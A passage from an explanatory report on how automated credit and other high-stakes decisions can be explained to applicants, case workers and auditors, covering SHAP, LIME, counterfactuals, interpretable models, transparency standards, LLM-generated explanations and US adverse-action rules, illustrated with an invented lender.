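The version that accounts for correlations can attribute part of a decision to something the formula never uses, such as a postcode that correlates with income. The version that ignores them avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of details that may not match any real person. Ignoring the correlations still seems better for telling an applicant what the lender's formula did with her data.

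### LIME's local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with a method called LIME. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME fits a simple formula to that neighbourhood:

1. A program makes many altered copies of the applicant, for example with an income of €27,000 or three missed payments.
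2. It runs the lender's model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance.
4. It selects a few inputs and fits a linear formula to the recorded scores. The fit minimises the squared errors multiplied by the weights, so close copies matter most.
5. It presents the weights in the fitted formula as the explanation.

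The invented lender's model is already linear, so LIME would essentially recover it if fitted to the raw values, with 4 points for each extra €1,000 of income, −30 for each missed payment and 4 for each year. These slopes are the same for every applicant. They show how much the score changes when an input changes, while the Shapley value of −40 shows how far this applicant's income put her score below the average. Ranking inputs by slope also depends on the units, since 4 points per €1,000 is the same as 40 points per €10,000.

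The size of the neighbourhood also matters when the model is curved. Suppose the lender gave no extra points for income above €60,000. For an applicant on €58,000, LIME would fit one straight line across the bend, with a slope between 0 and 4 depending on how many copies landed on each side of €60,000. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the fitted formula matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

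LIME has helped find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Even a rough explanation was enough to show a developer that the program had learned the wrong thing, but an applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs a more precise one.

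Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if particular weights replace its usual distance weights. They called this method Kernel SHAP. With the usual weights, the amounts LIME assigns may not add up to the applicant's score.

### Searching for a counterfactual

The refused applicant is 36 points short. An extra €9,000 of income would bring her to exactly 400. If she had missed one fewer payment, she would score 394, and the lender would still refuse her. If she had missed none, she would score 424. Nine more years at her address would also be enough, as would one fewer missed payment combined with an extra €1,500 of income.

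Attributions don't contain this information. Missed payments make the largest contribution in the comparison with all applicants, but removing one from her record would not get her the loan.

In a more complex model nobody can work out the changes by hand, so a program has to search for them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set up the search as the reverse of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data *x* to a new version *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

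λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the new score, y′ is the target (400 in the loan example) and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which give more weight to reaching the target, until the score is close enough. Starting the search from several random points can produce different counterfactuals.

The choice of distance determines which counterfactual is nearest. If the lender treats €10,000 of income and one missed payment each as a change of size 1, the extra €9,000 has a distance of 0.9 and is nearest. If the lender instead treats €5,000 as a change of size 1, the same raise has a distance of 1.8, and removing missed payments is nearer. The search would remove 1.2 of them, since 1.2 × 30 = 36, leaving her with 0.8 of a missed payment, which is impossible.

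Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies across the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change few inputs, which makes them easier to read. The method needs adjusting for an input like missed payments, because if more than half of the applicants have none, the typical variation is zero and the program cannot divide by it.

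The search produced impossible values when it was applied to a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. It was therefore run once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and the result nearer to the student's original data was kept. With a crude distance measure, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the weighted measure, the average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

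For both Black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the predictions are independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the result.

Even possible values can mislead if changing one input affects another. Suppose the applicant can earn €9,000 more only by taking a job in another city. Her years at the address would drop from 1 to 0, she would score 396, and the lender would refuse her again. The search did not account for this because it changed only her income.

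Wachter and colleagues deliberately left such causes out because a company would struggle to build an accurate model of how people's circumstances affect each other, let alone explain it to the public. They also point out that someone checking her file for mistakes doesn't need such a model, because an error in the income field does not change the address. This defence works better when people want to contest a decision than when they want to plan for the future, and whether counterfactuals help them do either is a separate question. Offering several varied counterfactuals, as they suggest, would at least give the applicant a choice.

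### Reruns and rival methods

Shapley values take a long time to compute exactly when a model has many inputs. The loan model has 4 groups S to consider for each input, but a model with 20 inputs has 524,288. Some models have shortcuts, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees. General-purpose SHAP software uses a sample of the groups and a sample of the reference applicants, so a second run can give a different answer.

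In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same SHAP method twice on the same model and the same refused applicant from a German credit dataset. The top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other. The lists did not overlap, although the prediction had not changed and the model was highly confident in it.

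The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reasons change completely. But they tested four datasets and several types of model, with 100 reference people per run, and found substantial changes in the top reasons throughout. Using more reference people can reduce these changes but takes more computing time. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds each. Summarising the reference group as a few typical people made the results steadier, but they could then differ sharply from those for the full group. A company could also make the software draw the same random sample every time, which would stop the reasons changing but wouldn't make them more accurate.

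Retraining the model can also change the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. For 23% of the pairs of inputs, the order of importance was unstable across the models. This is hard to avoid when two inputs carry nearly the same information. One model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second, so a faithful ranking will differ between them. The paper claims to prove that with correlated inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

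LIME appears to be less stable than SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as SHAP's. The researchers also grouped people's ages into bands before giving them to the model. The amount SHAP attributed to age changed roughly in step with the prediction (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), while the amount LIME attributed to it hardly did (about 0.10). They could not tell whether LIME's correlation was low because it measures slopes or because noise hid a real effect.

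The two methods can also rank inputs differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used both to rank a credit-risk system's inputs by overall importance. Eight of the top ten inputs were the same, but the order was only loosely related (the Kendall correlation was 0.43, where 1 means identical order, and was not statistically significant). LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Even two versions of SHAP can differ. In a credit case study in *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP and LIME both gave negative contributions to several middle and higher age bands, while Kernel SHAP gave those bands contributions close to zero. The study recommends presenting such results as uncertain.

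Practitioners know this problem but have no settled way of handling it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

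Two explanations of the same decision can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions measure different things, as do comparisons with different reference groups. But when two runs differ because of random variation, at least one is wrong, since both estimate the same number.

A lender can test a disputed reason by changing the relevant input and rerunning its model. The invented applicant's score would rise to 444 if she had the average income of accepted applicants, to 424 if she had a clean payment record, and only to 384 if she had lived at her address for six years. Either of the first two changes would have got her the loan, so an explanation that gives both income and missed payments as reasons is safer than one that depends on which of them ranks first.

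### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, then weighted the properties by what they take each article of the Act to require. In their reading of Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation, an explanation must be short and stable, and must name the inputs that influenced the output and no others. They also think it should be somewhat resistant to manipulation, but need not cover the model's full rationale.

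SHAP came first for Article 86, with 0.8 out of 1. It scored 5 for naming the right inputs, 4 for stability and 3 for brevity. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same decision, came second with 0.68. LIME scored 1 for stability and 2 for naming the right inputs, and its overall score is 0.4 by the same formula. DiCE, a program that generates varied sets of counterfactuals, also scored 1 for stability, but its overall score by that formula is 0.67.

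These ratings are informed opinion. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then revised each one using the published literature. They say the scores only compare the ten methods with each other and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's score of 5 applies to exact Shapley values. Results from Hwang and colleagues suggest that a 4 for stability is too high when the software relies on small samples.

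The averaging also hides differences that matter to an applicant. Anchors came second despite the lowest possible score for stability, because its explanations are short. Instability is less harmful in DiCE than in LIME. One run of DiCE might show that earning €9,000 more would change the decision, and another that clearing her missed payments would. The applicant can rely on both because running the model again confirms them, but two LIME runs that give different weights to income can't both be accurate.

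### The case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should avoid the problem by using interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. It claims that simple models often perform as well as opaque ones. This claim, which the NIST report cites, applies particularly to data made up of meaningful items such as income or age.

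Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, while a program called CORELS produced an alternative with only three rules. The alternative predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or if the person has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were about equally accurate. Her second example is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one that she had helped to build won a prize.

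CORELS finds short lists of rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to exist. A limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a larger, more varied set of such models is more likely to include one that people can read. She presents this as a theory that would explain the examples, and it does not guarantee a readable model for any particular lender.

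She objects that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of people. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but misstate its reasons. For example, a tool might predict arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could imitate the tool fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant who read that rule as an explanation would be misinformed about what the tool did.

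This objection is strongest against methods that build an imitation of the model, such as LIME. It doesn't apply in the same way to a counterfactual, because "With €9,000 more income you would have scored 400" is incomplete but exactly true of the invented lender's model. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people take account of facts outside the data, and that the smallest change may differ from person to person.

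An interpretable model has practical advantages beyond explanation. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-item forms will contain an error. A person can check three rules and her own age far more easily than 130 entries. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out, whereas many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

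But the loan example shows that even a readable formula can leave two defensible answers to what the main reason was. A readable model can also be secret. According to Rudin, the COMPAS documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. She sees the profit in secrecy as a major obstacle and proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would make organisations report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the lender.

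Critics reply that a good simple model is not always available. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which is why they developed SHAP. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains for images, but she cites interpretable image networks that compare each image with typical examples and are about as accurate. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack the staff, but she thinks the consequences of a flawed decision justify the effort. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though she was writing before large language models were widely used.

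In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin that post-hoc methods are weak but argues that language models have removed the choice Rudin relied on: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This argument is persuasive for a system that has to read letters or medical notes, but it is weak for a lender whose data are a few dozen numbers, because that lender does not need a language model to process them.

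Leonelli proposes using one system to read the documents and another to make the decision. In his example of a claim for benefits, a language model extracts facts such as employment status and income from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicitly linked facts with probabilities attached, then works out whether the person is eligible. Experts set up the network in advance, so a claimant could challenge a particular link in it. The language model's reading of the documents would remain opaque, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's categories the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model recorded the wrong income, the explanation would still accurately describe how the network reached its decision, but the decision would be based on an error.

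## How can an explanation be fitted to its reader?

A lender might use SHAP to find that an applicant's income lowered her score by 80 points. The lender still has to decide whether to show her that number, turn it into a sentence or leave it out. Its staff and auditors need different information than she does, so the lender has to produce tailored documentation, meaning separate written versions for different readers.

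### The IEEE ladder

IEEE's transparency standard P7001 sets a transparency scale for each kind of reader. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft, explains that the standard defines thresholds an assessor can test because transparency, unlike energy consumption, is not a single physical property. The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, was published on 4 March 2022 and is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Much of the standard concerns machines such as vehicles and care robots, but OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists medical recommender systems and chatbots as within the standard's scope.

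The middle column below follows Winikoff and colleagues' summary of the scale for end users. The right-hand column applies it to the invented lender.

| Level | What the end user gets | What the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works and, where relevant, its data | A written description |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A guide that users can explore, for example by selecting "missed payments" |
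| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | A record of the applicant's data and a method for computing reasons |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | A way to run the model on altered data |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A way to track what the user has asked and judge what they need next |

The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3. A lender can reach level 2 with material it writes once for everyone, but at level 3 its system has to retrieve each person's data and explain that person's result.

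At Level 4, the refused applicant still has to guess. She could ask about an extra €5,000 of income and learn that she would score 384, then try €10,000 and get 404. She could get the answer, €9,000, directly by asking the "how to be?" question on Winikoff and colleagues' own scoresheet. The scoresheet also includes "how to still be?", which asks what could change without affecting the result and might be useful to an approved borrower who is about to move house.

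A high P7001 level does not show that a system's explanations are true. Winikoff and colleagues note that their scoresheet covers the reliability of explanations, while P7001 does not. A system that answered every "why?" with an invented reason could therefore apparently reach level 3. They recommend generating explanations from the model itself or from a log of what it did, and testing any reasons that a separate model supplies.

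The standard has separate scales for four other groups. Members of the public and bystanders might need a warning that sensors are collecting information about them, while safety certifiers need to know how the developers tested the system. Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened, ideally from a detailed timeline. The fourth scale is for lawyers and expert witnesses. Of the five scales, the one for end users best suits a refused applicant's questions.

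Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Winikoff and colleagues, confirmed in interviews that people move between such roles. For example, a case worker changes roles whenever a customer phones to ask why the lender refused her.

### Layers, model cards and public records

Level 1 requires only general information, but one document can rarely suit everybody. A common solution is a layered format, like the one in the Dutch draft guidance. The invented lender could put a short notice beside its application form that states that a computer program scores applications, lists the three facts it uses and explains how to ask for reasons. The notice would link to a fuller page on how each fact affects the score, what the cut-off is and how to dispute a result. The third layer would be a technical file with the formula, the data used to build it and the test results.

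Many readers will stop at the notice, so it has to include anything that would give them a reason to read further, such as a program's involvement in the decision and their right to an explanation.

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard divides the records that public bodies publish about their algorithmic tools into two layers. The first is a short, plain description for the general public, and the second gives more technical detail for specialists. The records explain tools in general, so someone who was refused a benefit by a council could learn from one that the council uses a scoring tool and what the tool is for, but not how it scored her.

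Model cards are structured descriptions of a trained model, with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Researchers proposed them in 2019, and developers now publish them alongside models on sharing platforms. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that their readers are often developers too. The paper compares ten model cards with the requirements in 26 sets of ethical guidelines. All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation data, process and results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained how it would be kept accurate over time. In general, the cards covered what a model can do and how reliably, and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

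Even a complete model card would leave out much of what matters to a loan applicant. Many organisations might use the same model in different ways, so its card cannot include a particular lender's cut-off or the number to call about a mistake.

Some researchers have tried labels like those on fridges and washing machines. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 practitioners a label that summarised a model's predictive performance and resource use. Interviewees liked how simple it was compared with papers and model cards, though some misunderstood parts of it. One was reminded of shopping for a washing machine. That comparison shows a limit of the format, because a loan applicant can't choose between scoring models the way a shopper chooses between machines. The study also can't show how well labels work for complete novices, because only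 one participant was a beginner and nobody without any understanding of AI applied to take part.

### Length and terminology

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested short documents on a larger group that included laypeople. The researchers condensed a report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a card of short phrases and tables, with a scannable link to the full report. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant read the card for one supermarket system and the full report for another. One system identified customers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, the members of the public wrote an email either asking the supermarket to remove the system or thanking the supermarket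 for installing it.

| Members of the public | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of email (out of 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average number of arguments | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Time taken | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 49 | 63 |
| Share who preferred it | 30% | 70% |

The card helped developers and compliance experts, not just laypeople, write better emails. But the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from brevity, because the card also had a different layout and simpler wording. The experiment also did not test whether readers had understood the facts correctly. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, and gave high marks for specific arguments about matters such as risks, data and benefits. The card covered these topics under separate headings, which would have made such arguments easier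 to find.

Participants had mixed feelings about length. Several members of the public complained about jargon in the report, and one felt that understanding it required higher education. But one developer worried that such a simple card might be leaving something out. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one, though the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

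Plain wording depends on the choice of words as well as their number. The card's designers replaced "facial data" with "facial images", which is no shorter but tells people what the camera records. They kept most phrases under about 11 words and avoided technical terms, but the card still scored at the reading level of a 16- or 17-year-old on a standard readability formula. The research they reviewed also suggests writing "3 out of 10" instead of "30%" for people who find numbers difficult.

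### What different groups want to know

Developers and laypeople may agree on what matters but disagree about whether they have it. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or products based on it, and 56 people who work on or advise on AI policy. All three groups most wanted to be able to trust that an output was accurate and to know that their personal data were safe.

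Their other priorities differed:

- End users cared more than the other groups about accuracy, and rated sources and citations higher.
- Builders were more likely than end users to want to understand how a system works.
- Policymakers were the most likely to want to know whether AI had produced something, and they gave higher ratings to information about training data and to independent audits.

The researchers also listed 13 kinds of information, from plain-language explanations to audits, and asked participants how important each was and whether it was available in a tool they used. End users, builders and policymakers gave the items almost the same average importance, 82 to 84 out of 100. But end users reported that only 47% of the items were available on average, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. The largest gap for end users was in confidence indicators, which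 show how sure a system is of its output.

These figures measure what people think is available. The percentages exclude people who didn't know, and for some items there were many: 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits existed. Builders and end users probably differ partly because builders know where to look. For example, 80% of builders and 66% of end users said that privacy information was available, and 76% of builders but only 32% of end users had heard of model cards. A company could therefore close part of the gap by moving information to where its customers will see it.

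An explanation needs to fit what the reader is about to do with it as well as the type of reader, because the same person wants different things at different times. When end users imagined asking a chatbot a low-stakes question, 12% put the limits on what the chatbot should be used for among the three most useful items, compared with 44% when they imagined asking about their health.

The survey covered people who choose to use generative AI and can stop if they are dissatisfied. A refused applicant is in a different position and would probably care less about confidence indicators or citations than about the facts on her file.

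### One refusal for three readers

The invented lender could write to its refused applicant as follows:

> We have refused your loan application. Our computer program gave it 364 points, and we lend only to people with at least 400. The program used three facts: you earn €30,000 a year, you have missed two payments, and you have lived at your address for one year. Compared with the people we lend to, you lost the most points for your income, then for your missed payments. You would have had enough points with an income of €39,000, or with no missed payments. We may use different rules if you apply again. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with our decision, you can call us and a member of staff will review it.

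The case worker who takes an applicant's call needs to see where each fact came from, such as a payslip or a credit agency's report, and how correcting it would change the result. The screen should also show how much each fact contributed to the result, such as −80 for income, and list relevant things the program leaves out, such as savings or the reason the applicant missed payments.

An auditor needs the formula and its version number, the cut-off and who chose it, the applicant's data on the day of the decision, and the averages used to calculate the contributions. The auditor also needs the results for all the other applicants, to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

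| Version | What it can safely leave out | What would mislead if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's letter | The formula, exact contributions, less realistic ways to reach 400 | The facts used, either of the two changes it names |
| Case worker's screen | How the developers built the model, other applicants' results | The comparison group, what the program ignores |
| Auditor's file | The applicant's name, advice on applying again | Results for different groups, the original data |

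The letter improves on the Dutch regulator's rewritten refusal, which named only the factor with the greatest impact. If this letter mentioned only income, the applicant would have no reason to check her payment record, even though correcting it could get her the loan. Small changes in wording can also mislead. "With fewer missed payments" sounds more natural than "with no missed payments", but with one fewer she would still be refused.

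A case worker who doesn't know what the numbers mean could mislead the applicant. The −80 for income is relative to the average accepted applicant, who earns €50,000. Without knowing this, a case worker could easily tell her that she needs to make up 80 points, which would take another €20,000 in income. In fact she is only 36 points short, and another €9,000 would be enough.

Averages can mislead an auditor. Suppose the lender approved 600 of its last 1,000 applicants, but only 20 of the 100 who had recently moved to the country. The file could truthfully give an approval rate of 60% without showing that the rate for newcomers was 20%. This difference would not prove discrimination, but it would give him reason to examine how the model treats years at an address. The file should also state that the lender can't check its predictions about most of the people it refused, since it never finds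 out whether they would have repaid.

The lender should generate all three versions from a single record of the decision. If staff write each one separately, the letter and the screen may give different reasons, and the applicant will hear both when she calls.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A lender with thousands of applicants can't write each letter by hand. One option is to have a language model turn attribution scores into prose. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built a software package that does this with OpenAI's GPT models:

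1. The developer gives each input a readable name and a description, such as what the codes 0 and 1 stand for, and states what the model is for.
2. The developer selects a language and a type of reader, either "general" or "expert".
3. The package computes the SHAP values and puts them in a table. It sends this to the language model with an image of the SHAP chart and the descriptions.
4. Further instructions explain the chart's symbols and remind the language model that a prediction is not a certain conclusion.
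5. The language model generates the text, which the package displays with the chart.

The language model takes no part in the original prediction. It receives a table and writes text that fits it, drawing on its general knowledge of the subject. This knowledge lets it explain an unfamiliar term, but can also lead it to include factors that did not affect the decision.

The language model could misinterpret a sign. A positive contribution helps the applicant in the invented lender's model, but it would count against her in a model that predicts the risk of default. If the prompt doesn't make this clear, the language model could tell her that her missed payments had helped. While developing the package, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the individual's prediction, which a SHAP chart marks with similar symbols. The package therefore explains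 the symbols in its instructions. With the same mistake, the loan letter could give the applicant's score as 518, the average for accepted applicants, and leave her wondering why the lender had refused her.

Another error is to invent a cause. Dwiyanti and colleagues tried the package on a model that predicts liver disease from age, sex and blood tests. One sample explanation correctly reported that a high level of the enzyme GGT had raised a patient's predicted risk, but added "possibly due to alcohol use". The model had no information about drinking. A doctor would find the remark unsurprising, because alcohol can raise GGT, but a patient could easily think the model had a record of their drinking and might try to correct it. Similarly, a loan letter might add that two missed payments "suggest financial difficulty", when the program only counted them.

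Uncertainty can also be lost when a language model turns the numbers into prose. Hwang and colleagues found that two runs of SHAP could give entirely different top reasons for the same refusal. If the prompt includes only one value per input, it leaves out this variation, and the language model will probably name a "main reason" with no qualification. A reminder that the prediction is uncertain does not solve the problem, because the reasons are uncertain too. The lender would have to measure how much the values vary, include the range in the prompt, and check that it appears in the text.

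Dwiyanti and colleagues tested the explanations on five laypeople and two doctors, who rated their own understanding from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the chart alone, 2.64 with text from a simple prompt and 3.28 with text from the package. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2, and they preferred concise text. Some participants said that reading the explanation in their own language helped.

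These results are only a first indication because so few people took part. The laypeople's confidence that they understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but nobody tested their understanding or counted the errors in the text. An added remark about alcohol might even have made an explanation seem clearer.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a larger study with similar results. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations formatted for clinicians as more usable and trustworthy than raw SHAP charts. However, as experts in the subject, they would have been much better able than patients to notice an invented cause.

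For a model with three inputs, the lender can use fixed sentences with gaps for the applicant's figures, as in the letter above, instead of a language model, and check each sentence once. A language model becomes more useful with hundreds of inputs or a dozen languages. Even then, a separate program should compare every number and direction in the text with the original table, and hold back any letter that mentions a cause that isn't in the table. Checking the causes is harder because they can be worded in many ways.

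### Asking questions in a chat

Barbu and colleagues compared two tools that, unlike a letter, can answer follow-up questions: a dashboard with charts, tabs and sliders, and a chat assistant. Both explained the same simple model, which predicts heart disease, using the same methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals.

The assistant's design avoids most of the errors in the previous example. Its language model matches the question to a function from a list of 20, such as "show the most important features for patient 42". Another part of the system runs the function and puts the result into a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it can't reverse a sign or add a made-up cause.

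A language model can still choose the wrong function, or the right function for the wrong person. In a test with 343 messages, the best of six language models responded correctly 90% of the time. When a question gave no patient number, two of the others sometimes used patient 0 or 1 without saying so. The user would then get an accurate explanation of somebody else's prediction. In a bank's chat, this would also disclose one customer's data to another.

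Ten people took part in the comparison, but the researchers excluded five whose answers seemed AI-assisted or given only for the payment. The remaining five were health workers or students in health subjects, and none specialized in machine learning. When the researchers asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's result, four of the five answered correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, which they used for a different patient, all five instead named the most important feature for patients overall. The dashboard showed general and individual explanations side by side, and they had read the general one.

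The chat caused a different confusion, about which model made the predictions. When asked, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake might judge the heart-disease model by how fluent the chat is. Labeling each answer with the model that made the prediction could help.

Participants typically rated the chat two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood it, but trusted the two tools about equally. All three who were interviewed wanted the two combined. Five people are too few to settle which is better, and none of them was a patient asking about their own result. Barbu and colleagues also describe a study in which conversation helped 30 healthcare professionals understand a diabetes model's assessments, but that study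 didn't compare conversation with a dashboard. These studies didn't test how well a refused applicant would manage with either tool.

A chat also depends on the user knowing what to ask. The applicant with somebody else's missed payments on her file might ask only how to raise her score. A lender should therefore send a letter with the facts and main reasons without being asked, and offer the chat for follow-up questions.

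### Readers who cannot use charts

SHAP and LIME software usually presents its results as bar charts or coloured plots, which people who are blind or have low vision may be unable to use. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Only three discussed visual accessibility, mostly in connection with colour blindness, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment.

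They then built a program that predicts traffic flow and explains its predictions with LIME and SHAP, each in a simple and a detailed version. The program worked with screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. They added a written description to every chart on the advice of accessibility experts. They also gave the detailed SHAP chart keyboard controls and a sound for each data point.

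Three people with sight loss, two of them completely blind, tried simple and detailed versions of the explanations. All three found that the simple versions gave them a better overall understanding, and they preferred paragraphs or short lists to charts. Tables were difficult even when the screen reader announced the headings, because listeners had to keep the rows and columns in their heads. One participant could not follow the detailed SHAP explanation even with its description.

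The wording of that description may have been part of the problem. It gave instructions for reading the chart, including to observe whether a feature's values went with positive or negative SHAP values, which a blind person couldn't do. The description of the detailed LIME chart at least gave the results, with a score of 1,778.71 for road occupancy and 1,336.19 for speed, although a listener would probably prefer to hear that occupancy mattered somewhat more than speed.

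The session was too small to support general rules, but its lesson about descriptions applies to any chart. If the applicant refused a loan were blind, "This chart shows how each factor affected your score" would be useless to her. She would need a description of what the chart shows, such as "Your income lowered your score most, followed by your missed payments."

Operators' staff need accessible explanations too. Peixoto and colleagues imagined the user of their program as a blind traffic manager who had to decide whether to act on its predictions. A lender's blind case worker would also have difficulty with a table showing how much each factor contributed to a decision, and would need each contribution described in a sentence that includes its comparison group.

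## What do people receive in practice?

The longest-running attempt to give ordinary people reasons for automated decisions is the letter that US lenders send when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant what it has decided. If it refuses her, it must write to her and either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. (A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do this orally.)

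The applicant gets the letter whether or not she already knows her rights. But a lender that chooses the second option can leave out the reasons, and an applicant who doesn't reply learns only that the lender refused her.

### From points to reasons

A lender must give specific reasons and include every principal one. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant didn't score enough points. The invented lender from the earlier sections, which refused an applicant who scored 364 when she needed 400, would therefore have to name the factors that lowered her score.

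Official comments published with the regulation describe two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives an applicant. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. It can also use another method if the results are substantially similar.

Suppose the people who only just passed at the invented lender earn €35,000 on average, have missed 1.5 payments and have lived at their address for two years. Their average score is 403. The two methods then give these results for the refused applicant:

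| Comparison group | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −40 | −45 | −16 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −20 | −15 | −4 |

As with Shapley values, the main reason depends on the comparison group. The regulation allows either group, so a lender that named only one reason could choose between income and missed payments.

Whether to list years at address is harder to decide. She lost 16 points on it compared with all applicants, but only 4 compared with those who only just passed. The comments don't set a number of reasons, though they advise that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender could therefore list all three factors, but she might think years at address mattered as much as the other two.

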